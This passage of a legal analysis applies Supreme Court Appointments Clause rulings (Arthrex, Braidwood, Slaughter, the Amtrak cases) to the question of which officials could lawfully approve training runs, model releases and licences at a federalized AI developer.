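Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, and the Court's three liberal justices joined most of it. He noted that the Court had never before held that Congress broke the Constitution by letting a department head appoint an officer. The officers here were some 250 judges near the bottom of the organisation chart, below both the Director and the Secretary, and he found it odd to class them with ambassadors and cabinet members.

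Thomas argued that the patent judges were under tighter control than the Coast Guard judges whom the Court had accepted in *Edmond*. Unlike the Coast Guard's Judge Advocate General, the Director could influence a particular case by choosing the judges, sitting on the panel himself, or stopping the case. His rehearing panel could also reconsider any issue, including the facts, while the military appeals court's review was narrower. *Edmond* had considered all the means of control together, but the majority, he said, asked only whether one official could reverse a decision alone.

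Roberts replied that the test in *Edmond* is how much power an officer exercises free from a superior's control, which a place on an organisation chart does not settle. He thought unchecked power was, if anything, worse when held by someone many layers below the President. Thomas fairly points out that *Edmond* did not make review the whole test. But the opinion did single out the Coast Guard judges' inability to make a final decision, and Thomas could show the same of the patent judges only by relying on rehearing panels that the Director would have to stack.

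Thomas also objected that the majority never said whether the patent judges were principal or inferior officers. He argued that if they were principal officers, their appointments were invalid and Arthrex deserved a new hearing before properly appointed judges, as the defendant in *Ryder* had received. If they were inferior officers, the Secretary had appointed them correctly and there was no violation. Arthrex had not asked the Director to review the ruling, so no one had refused it a review. Thomas accused the majority of inventing a rule about how to divide power among executive officials, although the case was about who may appoint them.

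Roberts answered that the two descriptions were equivalent, because only a validly appointed principal officer could make a final decision of this kind for the executive branch. He didn't settle how to label the judges, but his answer is easy to apply. If the scientists on an AI panel were validly appointed as inferior officers, the government could probably keep them and their procedures, and would need only to give a Senate-confirmed superior the power to reverse their decisions.

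In a final part that no other justice joined, Thomas questioned *Edmond* itself. He set out three possible founding-era meanings of "inferior officer". The narrowest covered only officers ranked below both the department heads and a middle tier of "superior officers", while the broadest covered nearly everyone below the President, arguably even cabinet secretaries. None of the three requires a court to assess how closely an officer is supervised, and the patent judges were inferior officers under all of them. If a future majority adopted this view, a low-ranking official with only a nominal superior might lawfully make the final decision on a model.

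Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, argued that Congress should have some room to decide how much control a superior has over inferior officers. The Appointments Clause lets Congress assign the appointment of inferior officers "as they think proper", and nothing in the Constitution specifies the degree of control required. Breyer wanted courts to ask why Congress had limited the Director's power and what effect the limit would have. In his view, patents are technical, the judges need expertise, and Congress had good reason to keep politics out of individual cases. The Director still controlled policy through regulations, guidance and precedents, and lacked only the power to decide for himself how that policy applied to a particular patent.

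Breyer's argument carries over well to AI. A secretary could decide how much risk is acceptable, and scientists could then decide whether a model meets that standard without anyone pressuring them to change a test result. Breyer warned that judges cannot easily foresee what tasks "present or future technological changes will call for". He also doubted that judges know enough about running agencies to write detailed rules for them.

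The majority replied briefly to Breyer that his approach rested on dissents from earlier cases, and that the Court's opinions in those cases supported the majority. Gorsuch replied more fully in his own opinion, questioning whether the patent judges were as independent as Breyer supposed. He repeated an inventors' group's account of a lawyer who left a large technology company to become a patent judge, presided over dozens of challenges brought by that company, and went back to work there after six years. The company won 96% of those challenges. The people qualified to evaluate a frontier model would often come from a handful of AI companies too. Protecting them from a secretary's control would not remove their former employers' influence or their hope of being hired again.

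Policy is also hard to separate from its application in practice. With thousands of patent rulings a year, the Director can let one mistaken ruling go and correct a bad trend through guidance. A federalized developer might release only a few major models a year, so each approval would in effect set policy, and guidance issued afterwards might come too late.

### Two limits on the holding

Thomas asked where the majority's rule would stop, and whether a prosecutor would need approval from a Senate-confirmed official to offer a plea bargain, or an FBI agent to use deadly force in an emergency. Roberts replied that many decisions by inferior officers do not commit the executive branch to using its power in a particular way, and that "we do not address supervision outside the context of adjudication". The patent judges were deciding a dispute between named companies over whether a particular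 patent was valid. Approving a training run looks different, so a court would have to decide whether the rule applies to it.

The majority also declined, as the Court had in *Edmond*, to offer an exclusive test for distinguishing principal from inferior officers. Under the statute, no superior could reverse the patent judges' rulings and the Secretary could not dismiss them without cause, and the Court ruled on that combination. It left open whether officials can be inferior officers if a superior can dismiss them at any time but cannot overturn their decisions.

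## Is the power to dismiss enough? Kennedy v. Braidwood Management

Two rulings from before *Arthrex* are relevant because in each the judges struck down officials' protection against dismissal and then had to decide whether those officials were principal or inferior officers.

### Accounting regulators and royalty judges

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) was about a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the board's members but could dismiss them only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the President could dismiss the commissioners only for cause too. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not put two layers of protection between the President and the board. It struck out the board members' protection so that the Commission could dismiss them at will, and then had "no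 hesitation" in concluding that they were inferior officers.

The board could take significant enforcement action largely without the Commission, which could not make it start an investigation. But the *Harvard Law Review* blog's essay *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* points out that, besides the power to dismiss, the Court relied on the Commission's "other oversight authority", which included approving and altering the board's rules and sanctions. The case therefore doesn't show that the power to dismiss would have been enough by itself.

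*Intercollegiate Broadcasting System v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2012) comes closer. Three royalty judges set the rates that webcasters pay to play recorded music. The Librarian of Congress, whom the Senate confirms, appointed the judges but could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect of duty, and no executive official could reverse the rates they set. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this made them principal officers. It then struck down the limits on dismissing them and held that they were now inferior officers, although the Librarian still could not directly reverse their decisions. The court reasoned that the threat of dismissal, together with the Librarian's influence over the legal and policy questions in their work, gave the Librarian enough control over them.

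A power to dismiss works mostly before a decision, because dismissing someone afterwards leaves the decision in place, as the majority in *Arthrex* noted. An official who knows what the superior wants and expects to be dismissed for defying it decides accordingly. The Supreme Court called this effect "here-and-now subservience" in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) and traced it to an official's "presumed desire to avoid removal". That desire may be weak among the people qualified to judge frontier models, since a researcher with a standing offer from a private AI company has little reason to fear losing a government post.

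### Sixteen volunteers

The US Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* The case concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of 16 unpaid medical experts who serve staggered four-year terms. They grade preventive services based on the evidence. An "A" means a high certainty of substantial net benefit, and a "B" means at least a moderate certainty of moderate net benefit. More than 40 services have an A or B, including cancer screenings, statins and nicotine patches.

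For its first 26 years the Task Force only gave advice. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover every service graded "A" or "B" at no cost to the patient. The volunteer members became officers because their votes now bound private companies, but an official below the department head kept appointing them until June 2023, when the Secretary of Health and Human Services reappointed them all in response to the lawsuit. Members of a panel of outside AI evaluators could also become officers without any change in how they are appointed, if Congress required a federalized developer to follow their recommendations.

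Congress called the Task Force "independent" and provided that its members and recommendations should be, "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". It also required the Secretary to set an interval of at least one year between a recommendation and the date insurers had to comply.

Braidwood Management runs a health and wellness centre and insures about 70 employees. It wanted to leave certain drugs out of its plan and charge patients for other services. Braidwood and several other plaintiffs argued that the Task Force's members were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed. The government at first denied that the members were officers, but on appeal it argued that they were inferior officers under the Secretary.

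The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for Braidwood. It accepted that the Secretary could dismiss the members at will, but it read the statute to give them "complete autonomy" over their recommendations. Because nobody supervised their actual work, the court held that they were principal officers despite the Secretary's power to dismiss them.

### Dismissal and the power to block

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, relied on the Secretary's power to dismiss the members and on a separate power to block their recommendations.

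No statute expressly let the Secretary dismiss anyone from the Task Force. Kavanaugh inferred the power from the Secretary's authority to appoint the members. He relied on a presumption, dating back to an 1839 case, that whoever appoints an officer may dismiss that officer at will unless Congress provides otherwise. The same presumption would apply if a statute let a secretary appoint an AI release official. But civil-service laws, which protected the patent judges in *Arthrex*, might also protect a salaried release official from dismissal at will.

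Kavanaugh wrote that an officer whom a principal officer can dismiss at will "typically qualifies as an inferior officer". He pointed to the chief clerks of the first departments in 1789, who served at their secretaries' pleasure. Braidwood could not name any principal officer in the executive branch whom someone other than the President could dismiss at will. That is useful evidence for the government, though it may only show that Congress has seldom given unreviewable power to someone so easy to dismiss.

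Kavanaugh then explained how the Secretary could use dismissal to stop a particular recommendation. The Secretary could ask the members to reconsider it, dismiss those who refused, appoint replacements, and ask the new panel to withdraw it. The interval of a year or more left "plenty of time" to do so. So even this part of the opinion relied on the interval as well as dismissal, because without the interval a recommendation could have bound insurers before the Secretary had replaced anyone.

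This method looks similar to the panel-packing that Chief Justice Roberts had condemned in *Arthrex*, though Kavanaugh did not discuss the resemblance. One difference is that the patent statute barred the Director from reviewing rulings, so packing a panel was a way around a limit Congress had set. Another is that if the Secretary dismissed half a panel of doctors, the public would know who had done it.

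The majority read several statutes together to find that the Secretary could block the Task Force's recommendations. One puts the Public Health Service, which the majority thought included the Task Force, under the Secretary's "supervision and direction". A 1966 reorganisation plan transferred the service's functions to the Secretary. The Affordable Care Act lets the Secretary make regulations, and it requires coverage only for services whose grades are "in effect". Kavanaugh concluded that the Secretary could direct that a grade was not in effect, or require by regulation that the Secretary approve each grade before it took effect. The department already had a similar regulation for its vaccine advisers, whose recommendations take effect only once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them.

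The Court found powers both to dismiss and to review, so it said it did not have to decide whether dismissal "suffices on its own". But it treated a power to review as potentially enough without at-will dismissal, at least for officers who decide cases, since the patent judges had kept their job protection after *Arthrex*.

### What "independent" did not do

Braidwood argued that members whom the Secretary could dismiss at will were not "independent", so Congress must have meant to protect them. Kavanaugh answered that Congress must use very clear language to take away the power to dismiss. Congress often does so, typically by limiting dismissal to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It had also protected members of certain research ethics boards in the same Public Health Service from dismissal without cause. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court had held that calling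 a housing finance agency "independent" did not protect its acting director from dismissal at will.

The majority thought "independent" referred mainly to the members' outside ties. The members came from universities, hospitals and professional associations, and Congress did not want them to represent those bodies. Even if the word also covered political pressure, it would protect the members only while they were forming their recommendations, which the Secretary could still block. Kavanaugh added that if there was any doubt, the Court should prefer a reasonable reading that kept the appointments lawful.

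If Congress created an "independent" AI safety panel and said no more, a court would probably read the word the same way. The scientists would have to put aside loyalties to former employers, but a secretary could probably still dismiss them. Whether the secretary could also overrule them would depend on the rest of the statute.

### Blocking and compelling

Finally, Braidwood argued that the Secretary might be able to keep an "A" or "B" grade from taking effect but could not order the Task Force to award one. The majority held that a superior needs only the power to block a subordinate's decisions, not the power to compel a decision the subordinate has declined to make.

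Kavanaugh noted that the Secretary might be able to compel some grades by replacing members who would not award them, but this did not matter because the Task Force imposes nothing on anyone when it declines to recommend a service. Insurers remain free to cover the service or not. The precedents supported this conclusion. The Securities and Exchange Commission could not make the accounting board start an investigation, and nobody could tell the Coast Guard judges or the patent judges how to rule initially.

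A release official could therefore be an inferior officer even if the Secretary of Energy had no power to order a release. Congress might want that arrangement because either the official or the Secretary could block the release of a dangerous model. If the official refused to approve a model that the Secretary wanted to release, the Secretary would have to persuade or replace the official.

Withdrawal is harder to fit into this scheme. If only the official could withdraw a model and the Secretary could not order a withdrawal, the official's refusal would look like a failure to act, which *Braidwood* would excuse. But the government would still be offering a harmful model to the public, and the Secretary would have no way to stop it. A court might well see the refusal as an unreviewable decision to continue the release. Congress could avoid the problem by letting the Secretary end a release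 as well as prevent one.

### Thomas's dissent

Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch. He objected mainly that Congress had never given the Secretary the power to appoint the Task Force. The statute provides that the director of a research agency in the department "shall convene" the Task Force. The majority read "convene" to include choosing the members, and held that the 1966 reorganisation plan, which Congress ratified in 1984, transferred the director's power to the Secretary.

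Thomas replied that the President may "convene" both houses of Congress but does not choose their members. He also argued that a plan from 1966 could not transfer a power that Congress first created in 1999. Senate confirmation is the default even for inferior officers, and he thought only an explicit statute could displace it. As an example, he cited a second deputy for the Comptroller of the Currency, a position Congress created in 1908 without saying who should fill it. The Treasury Secretary appointed the Comptroller and the first deputy, but the Attorney General concluded that the Secretary could not appoint the second.

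Berry and Brandt, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, call this debate unexpected, since the Court had taken the case to decide whether the members were principal or inferior officers. Three dissenting justices would have required Senate confirmation because of one badly chosen verb in the statute. A statute on AI releases should therefore say that the Secretary "shall appoint" the official, and the Secretary should make the choice personally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, case law suggests that subordinates or outsiders may help select candidates, but that delegating the whole appointment power might be unconstitutional.

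Thomas also disputed that the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) supervised the Task Force. He thought Congress had made it a separate body that answered directly to the President, and he quoted a statement on the website of the research agency (AHRQ) that the Task Force's work "does not require AHRQ or HHS approval". He read the interval of at least a year as letting the Secretary decide when insurers had to comply, but not whether they had to.

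He also pointed out that the majority's approach was circular. Once the majority had decided that the Secretary appointed the members, it had to find that the Secretary supervised them, because otherwise the appointments would be unconstitutional. This is a fair criticism of how the Court read the health statutes. The same reasoning would encourage judges to read a power of review into an AI statute that doesn't mention one, as the old public land cases already do.

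In dissent, Thomas also described the precedents on inferior officers as based on whether a superior can dismiss the officers at will and whether the superior can review or command what they do. He did not propose a different test or say whether the power to dismiss is enough by itself.

### Lower courts after Braidwood

The *Harvard Law Review* blog's essay found only one decision that had applied the new analysis by 9 November 2025. In *Manis v. United States Department of Agriculture*, a federal trial judge in North Carolina treated dismissal and reversal as the "dispositive" questions about the status of the department's Judicial Officer. The case was easy because the Secretary of Agriculture could both dismiss the Judicial Officer at will and review his decisions. The Eleventh Circuit also described *Braidwood* in a case involving Walmart, but did not have to apply the test because the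 parties agreed that the officials were inferior officers.

The essay describes two ways the powers to dismiss and review might interact. A court might ask only whether a superior has each power, or it might weigh them together, so that a strong power to dismiss makes up for a limited power to review. The essay suggests that the present Court would probably prefer the first approach, since it likes clear rules. But the essay's table of possible combinations has a question mark where a superior can dismiss an officer at will but lacks full power to reverse the officer's decisions. Before *Braidwood*, the Third Circuit had held that officers with unreviewable authority were principal officers, without considering whether anyone could dismiss them.

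### Trump v. Slaughter

A year after *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made the power to dismiss more important. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Commission's statute allowed the President to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld that provision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commissioners exercised "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" powers and no executive power.

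On 29 June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the protection was unconstitutional, and it overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to the President, so he must be able to dismiss the officials who use it on his behalf. Otherwise voters could not hold him responsible for what they did.

Roberts found that the Commission exercises executive power in all its main activities, which are making rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing in court. An agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, he wrote, exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". An official who approves the government's own AI models would have only a weak argument that this reasoning doesn't apply because the job regulates nobody.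 *Slaughter* builds on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court upheld the President's power to dismiss a postmaster in Oregon. A post office provides a public service, and so would a federalized developer.

The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. It left open the status of the Federal Reserve, which may belong to a separate tradition that began with the early national banks, and of the Tax Court and similar tribunals. It also observed that some congressionally chartered bodies, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, exercise no executive power. A federalized developer with a corporate charter might claim the same status, but that would be difficult if federal officials controlled its decisions on training and release.

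The opinion is least clear about inferior officers. Slaughter was a principal officer, and Gorsuch wrote in his concurrence that the holding concerned principal officers. But Roberts wrote broadly of "subordinates" and quoted James Madison on a chain of dependence that reached "the lowest officers". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, complained that the majority "studiously ignores" what its reasoning means for inferior officers and civil servants. The majority in *Slaughter* did not overrule *United States v. Perkins* (1886), a case about a naval cadet engineer in which the Court held that Congress may limit the dismissal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint.

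*Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the first trial court to consider the point held that *Perkins* remains good law. The case concerned Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whom the administration dismissed in February 2025. Judge Michael Nachmanoff doubted that she was an officer but held that Congress could protect her either way. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has sided with the government in other cases. It held that the Constitution prevents it from hearing an appeal from anyone whom an agency can characterise as an inferior officer.

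An appeal about immigration judges has brought the dispute to the Federal Circuit. The judges' *Corrected Opening Brief* (2026) argues that Congress may regulate how inferior officers are dismissed. The Federal Circuit Bar Association (2026), in a brief supporting neither side, argues that review by a principal officer can preserve accountability. Baker and colleagues defend *Perkins* on similar grounds, reasoning that the President keeps control of executive power even if an inferior officer is hard to dismiss, because a principal officer can override that officer's decisions. That argument would not support protecting a release official from dismissal if nobody could override the official's approvals.

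If the government's broader view prevailed, every inferior officer with executive power would be dismissible at will. Courts would then have to decide whether the power to dismiss officers is enough to make them inferior. If it were enough, almost nobody who worked under a department head could be a principal officer, and the rule in *Arthrex* would have very little effect.

### An official who can be dismissed but not overruled

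Suppose Congress lets the Secretary of Energy appoint an official to approve model releases, and lets the Secretary dismiss that official at any time, but allows nobody to reverse an approval. The government could defend the appointment with *Intercollegiate*, in which the royalty judges' rates remained irreversible. It could also quote Kavanaugh's statement that officers like this are "typically" inferior, and point out that Braidwood Management had found no counterexample.

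A challenger would start with *Arthrex*. In that case, decided nine years after *Intercollegiate*, the Supreme Court added review of the judges' decisions instead of removing their protection from dismissal. In *Braidwood*, the Fifth Circuit had called the Task Force's members principal officers because it believed the Secretary could dismiss but not overrule them. The Supreme Court reversed because it found the Secretary could do both, so it did not reject the Fifth Circuit's view of what the law requires when a superior can only dismiss.

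The government's case would be strongest for decisions that a successor could undo. If the official approved a hosted release against the Secretary's wishes, the Secretary could replace the official with someone who could shut off access within days. A successor could similarly undo a decision to start a training run. This is close to the method Kavanaugh described, in which the Secretary replaces the panel's members and the new panel withdraws the recommendation.

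Dismissing the official after the weights were published would not work, because the successor could not withdraw them. Dismissal would prevent the release only if the Secretary learned of the plan in time. No court has yet classified officers by whether a successor could undo their decisions, and in *Edmond* the Court considered legal power, not practical consequences. Still, when Kavanaugh described dismissal as a way to block a decision, he assumed that the Secretary had a year to use it.

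## Do these rules cover training runs and model releases?

The patent judges in *Arthrex* decided a dispute between companies over a patent. An official who approved a release at a federalized AI developer would be deciding what the government does with something it owns, which looks more like management than judging. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court was not addressing supervision outside adjudication, so it is unclear how far his reasoning applies to that official.

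The manager of a federal laboratory would almost certainly need a Senate-confirmed superior under *Edmond*. The stricter rule in *Arthrex*, that a superior must be able to review the decision itself, would matter if a statute put a secretary in charge of the laboratory but barred the secretary from reversing a particular approval.

### The argument for a looser rule

When a federal laboratory publishes its own model, it does not decide anyone's rights. No company loses a patent, pays a penalty or has to change how it works. In *Arthrex*, by contrast, the Supreme Court described the judges as "adjudicating the public rights of private parties". The official deciding on a release would not hear from opposing parties. Agencies make many similar decisions about their own property, such as which satellite to launch or which dataset to publish. A decision to start training also seems to fit Roberts's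 remark that many inferior officers' decisions do not bind the executive branch, because a secretary could stop the run the next day.

*Braidwood* offers further support. The Secretary of Health and Human Services perhaps could not order the Task Force to award an "A" or "B" grade. The Supreme Court said this did not matter, partly because there is "less cause for concern" about unsupervised officers when the government "is not regulating private parties". The Court also said that the power to review had taken on "particular importance" for officers who decide cases, which suggests that it may matter less for others. A lawyer defending an official whose release decisions cannot be reviewed could argue that the official neither regulates private parties nor decides cases, so a secretary's power to dismiss the official is enough supervision.

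That argument applies the *Braidwood* passage too broadly. The passage was about doctors declining to act, whereas publishing a model is an act that affects other people.

The Appointments Clause also does not appear to treat officials more leniently because they regulate nobody. The first officers it names are ambassadors, whose main job is to represent the country abroad. The Secretary of Defense spends far more time running the armed forces than regulating private citizens, and nobody doubts that the Secretary is a principal officer.

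### The argument for the same rule

*Edmond* defines inferior officers by who supervises them, without mentioning judges. In *Braidwood* the Court applied that definition to doctors who wrote general recommendations for the whole country, with no parties before them. Justice Kavanaugh still asked whether the doctors could make a final decision for the United States without the Secretary's permission, the same question that had decided *Arthrex*. The case shows that the justices look for a superior's review outside adjudication too, but it doesn't prove that such review is indispensable there, because the Secretary could also dismiss the doctors.

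Roberts's reasoning in *Arthrex* also applies beyond judges. He wrote that executive officials' activities may take "legislative" or "judicial" forms but are still exercises of executive power, for which the President is responsible. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court likewise treated making rules, deciding cases and suing in court as executive power. If the President is responsible for this work whatever form it takes, there is no obvious reason to exempt management from supervision.

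Publishing weights also commits the United States more firmly than a patent ruling does, because the Director can now reverse a panel that wrongly cancels a patent, but nobody can retrieve published weights. Roberts presumably meant decisions that legally bind the executive branch. Publication does not, since the Secretary could still take down the download page. But a binding decision is a problem because a superior who disagrees with it must accept the result, and that is equally true of published weights. No court has yet extended the rule on this ground.

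Governments take irreversible practical steps every day without a cabinet secretary's signature. NASA, for example, cannot bring back a rocket after launch. But its Senate-confirmed administrator could have ordered the launch team to stop, so the arrangement is consistent with *Edmond*. A closer comparison would be a statute that forbade the administrator to stop the launch.

On balance, the argument for the same rule is stronger when a decision cannot be undone, while the looser rule is quite plausible for an ordinary training run.

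### Amtrak, a government company

The closest example is a long dispute over Amtrak, which involved a government-controlled company and a decision outside ordinary adjudication. Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks owned by freight railroads, and since 1973 federal law has given its trains preference over freight. In 2008 Congress, concerned about delays, told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, to write performance standards together. If they did not finish within 180 days, any party involved could ask the Surface Transportation Board, an independent regulator, to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision would be binding.

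Amtrak and the Railroad Administration issued the standards in May 2010, and nobody asked for an arbitrator. Amtrak's trains had to be on time at least 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the route and year. Freight railroads could cause no more than 900 minutes of delay per 10,000 miles Amtrak's trains travelled. Poor performance could lead to an investigation, and a freight railroad that failed to give Amtrak preference might have to pay damages.

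The freight railroads sued, arguing that Congress could not give a private company a share in regulating them. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2013, relying partly on a statute that said Amtrak "is not a department, agency, or instrumentality" of the government. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), holding that actual federal control mattered more than the statute's label. The Secretary of Transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock. The President had appointed most of the board with the Senate's consent, and the executive branch believed he could dismiss those members at will. Amtrak had also received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies over its first 43 years.

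Therefore, if the government controlled a federalized AI developer as closely as it controls Amtrak, a statute calling the developer a private company would not exempt it from the Constitution's separation-of-powers rules. The 2015 decision left it to the D.C. Circuit to decide which of Amtrak's managers were officers and whether their appointments were valid.

### The vote of Amtrak's president

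Justice Samuel Alito joined the Court's opinion but wrote separately about its possible consequences. He first noted that federal officers must take an oath to support the Constitution and receive a commission. The freight railroads said that Amtrak's board members took no oath, and the government had not replied to this. A federalized AI developer that kept its existing executives would immediately face the same question.

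Alito then argued that Amtrak's president had to be a principal officer. The board had nine members: the Secretary of Transportation, seven others whom the Senate had confirmed, and Amtrak's president, whom the other eight chose. Alito reasoned that the people who head an agency must be principal officers, and that this includes every member of a board because any of them might cast the deciding vote.

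The government answered that Amtrak's president was an inferior officer because the rest of the board could dismiss him. Alito thought this would not help when the board was evenly divided, because the members who had just won with the president's vote would have no reason to dismiss him. The same problem could arise at an AI company with a similar board if the chief executive broke a four-to-four tie over publishing a model's weights. Congress could avoid the problem by denying the chief executive a vote or requiring Senate confirmation.

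No court has ruled on Alito's argument. The D.C. Circuit did not reach the question in 2016. According to a case summary from Midpage, a trial court later found the challenge to Amtrak's board moot because Congress had by then required Senate confirmation of the voting members.

Alito also questioned whether Amtrak's board could appoint the company's president. Congress could give the board that power only if the board headed a department, which must be a freestanding part of the executive branch. Amtrak might instead belong to the Department of Transportation, because the Secretary of Transportation sat on its board and could exempt it from some statutory requirements. An AI company inside the Department of Energy would have the same problem. If its release official was an inferior officer, Congress could let the Secretary of Energy appoint that official, but not the company's board.

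### The arbitrator with the last word

Alito also thought the arbitration provision was unconstitutional. A private arbitrator could not make binding rules for the railroad industry, and the government did not claim otherwise. The government asked the Court to assume the arbitrator would be a public official. Alito asked, "As to that 'binding' decision, who is the supervisor?" In his view, nothing final should appear in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, unless a presidential appointee has at least signed off on it.

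He was writing only for himself, but the D.C. Circuit reached the same result a year later in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, where Brown (2016) wrote for a three-judge panel. The government argued that the arbitrator would be an inferior officer because the job was limited to one dispute over one set of standards. The Supreme Court had relied on similar features of the independent counsel's job in *Morrison*. Brown answered that this argument confused authority with supervision, and that under *Edmond* only supervision separates principal officers from inferior ones. The statute did not let the Surface Transportation Board review the arbitrator's decision, so the arbitrator had to be a principal officer, even though Brown called the position "banal".

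This was part of the court's holding. In a letter to House Speaker Paul Ryan, the Department of Justice described it as one of two reasons the court had invalidated the standards. The other was Amtrak's financial interest in regulating its competitors.

The ruling is useful for AI because the arbitrator would have settled the text of general standards when two government bodies disagreed, rather than judging anyone's past conduct. The D.C. Circuit had therefore asked, five years before *Arthrex*, who could review a final decision made outside ordinary adjudication.

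The case has limited value as a precedent, though. The standards put pressure on private railroads, while publishing a government model would not put such pressure on private companies. The court also did not discuss whether anyone could dismiss the arbitrator, and its ruling does not bind other courts of appeals. *Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation*, the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, notes that a workable line between principal and inferior officers has been hard to find.

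In 2018 the D.C. Circuit removed the arbitration provision and let the rest of the scheme stand. Without an arbitrator, Amtrak could no longer impose a standard that the Railroad Administration opposed. Congress might likewise require an AI laboratory and a safety agency to agree before a release. Without a tie-breaker, a deadlock would prevent the release. If an outside expert could break the deadlock and nobody could overrule the expert, the expert would need Senate confirmation under the 2016 ruling.

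### Running the government's own laboratory

The *Edmond* requirement would almost certainly cover officials at a government laboratory who start training runs, allow runs to continue past a capability threshold, or release or withdraw finished models. These officials would need either Senate confirmation or a Senate-confirmed superior who actually supervised their work.

It is much less certain that the superior must be able to reverse each decision. For training runs and hosted releases, a court might well accept a secretary who could dismiss the official at will and issue general instructions. For publishing weights, a court would more likely than not want a superior who could stop the release beforehand, but no court has said so. The question arises only if Congress limits the secretary's authority. If the statute simply puts the secretary in charge, the secretary probably has the power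 to refuse a release.

A laboratory official could also become a regulator even if the daily work stayed the same. If Congress required hospitals to use only AI models that the laboratory had approved for release, the official's decisions would bind private organisations, as the Task Force's grades did after 2010. The argument for a looser rule would then be much weaker.

### Licensing or blocking private models

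The government could also control frontier AI without owning any of it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a system in which private developers would need permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. They compare this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. In their view, Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency these powers.

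The constitutional rule would very likely apply here. The Administrative Procedure Act treats licensing as adjudication, so a ruling on one company's model looks like the kind of decision that *Arthrex* covers. The Court did not say that it was using the Act's definition, but a licensing official would be deciding a named company's rights under federal law. An order like the one that cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would also bind a particular company. General rules, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, would be closer to the Amtrak standards and the Task Force's grades, but a court would probably still ask whether a Senate-confirmed official could block such rules.

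Refusals need different treatment in a licensing system. If an official at the government's own laboratory refuses to release a model, nobody outside the government loses a right, and *Braidwood* suggests that the secretary need not be able to order the release. But a licensing official who refuses a private company's model restricts that company, so a Senate-confirmed superior should be able to reverse refusals as well as approvals. Otherwise the subordinate would make the executive branch's final decision on a private company's rights.

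Mark and Scher also advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. If a statute promised a licence to any developer whose model passed certain tests, a developer that passed would have a strong claim to a fair procedure before the government refused the licence. This constitutional protection is separate from the rules on appointments, so validly appointing the official who decides would not satisfy it.

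A federalized developer that sells its own models also should not license its competitors. In the 2016 ruling, Brown held for the D.C. Circuit that Congress had violated due process by letting Amtrak, which had a duty to maximise its revenues, help regulate railroads that competed with it for track. Under that ruling, a chartered company could not both compete in an industry and regulate it. The opinion relied on *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court had struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. Licensing by a laboratory with no duty to make money would be easier to defend, but it would be safer to give the job to a separate agency.

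### Deciding disputes over access

A company or university might claim that the laboratory had wrongly denied it access to a model. The company might say that officials had closed its account without good reason, and the university might say that a statute had promised access to researchers. If Congress set up a panel to hear and decide such disputes, the panel would be adjudicating private parties' rights, and *Arthrex* would apply almost directly. If a department head appointed the panel's members and they had protection from dismissal, a Senate-confirmed official would have to be able to review their rulings.

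The only real doubt concerns contract disputes. Many customers would use the laboratory's models under an agreement with the government, and their disputes might go to a body like the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, whose status *Arthrex* left open. The government could argue that such a board only interprets a contract the government has made, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument when designing a new panel.

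If the armed forces wanted a model that the laboratory was withholding, the dispute would be between two federal bodies. No private party's rights would be at stake, and the President could settle it. If Congress instead gave the final decision to a panel, its members would be in much the same position as the Amtrak arbitrator, and in the D.C. Circuit they would probably need Senate confirmation.

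### Who could go to court

A federal court will hear a challenge only from someone with standing. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the challenged conduct caused or will cause and that a ruling would likely remedy. Believing that the government has violated the Constitution is not enough.

A private developer that had been refused a licence would easily meet this test, as would a customer whose account the laboratory had closed. The plaintiffs in *Braidwood* could challenge how the doctors were appointed because the doctors' decisions affected the plaintiffs' health plans.

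A plaintiff may be able to challenge an official's power before the official uses it. The freight railroads challenged the arbitration provision although no arbitrator had ever been appointed. Alito explained that the threat of arbitration was meant to push Amtrak and the Railroad Administration to compromise, so the fact that they had compromised did not defeat the challenge. He cited a 1991 case about a board with a veto over an airport authority's plans, in which the Supreme Court found standing because knowledge of the veto had undoubtedly influenced the authority. The D.C. Circuit later rejected the government's renewed objection that nobody had used the arbitration provision. A developer that had removed a feature from its model to avoid a hearing before an invalidly appointed panel could make a similar argument.

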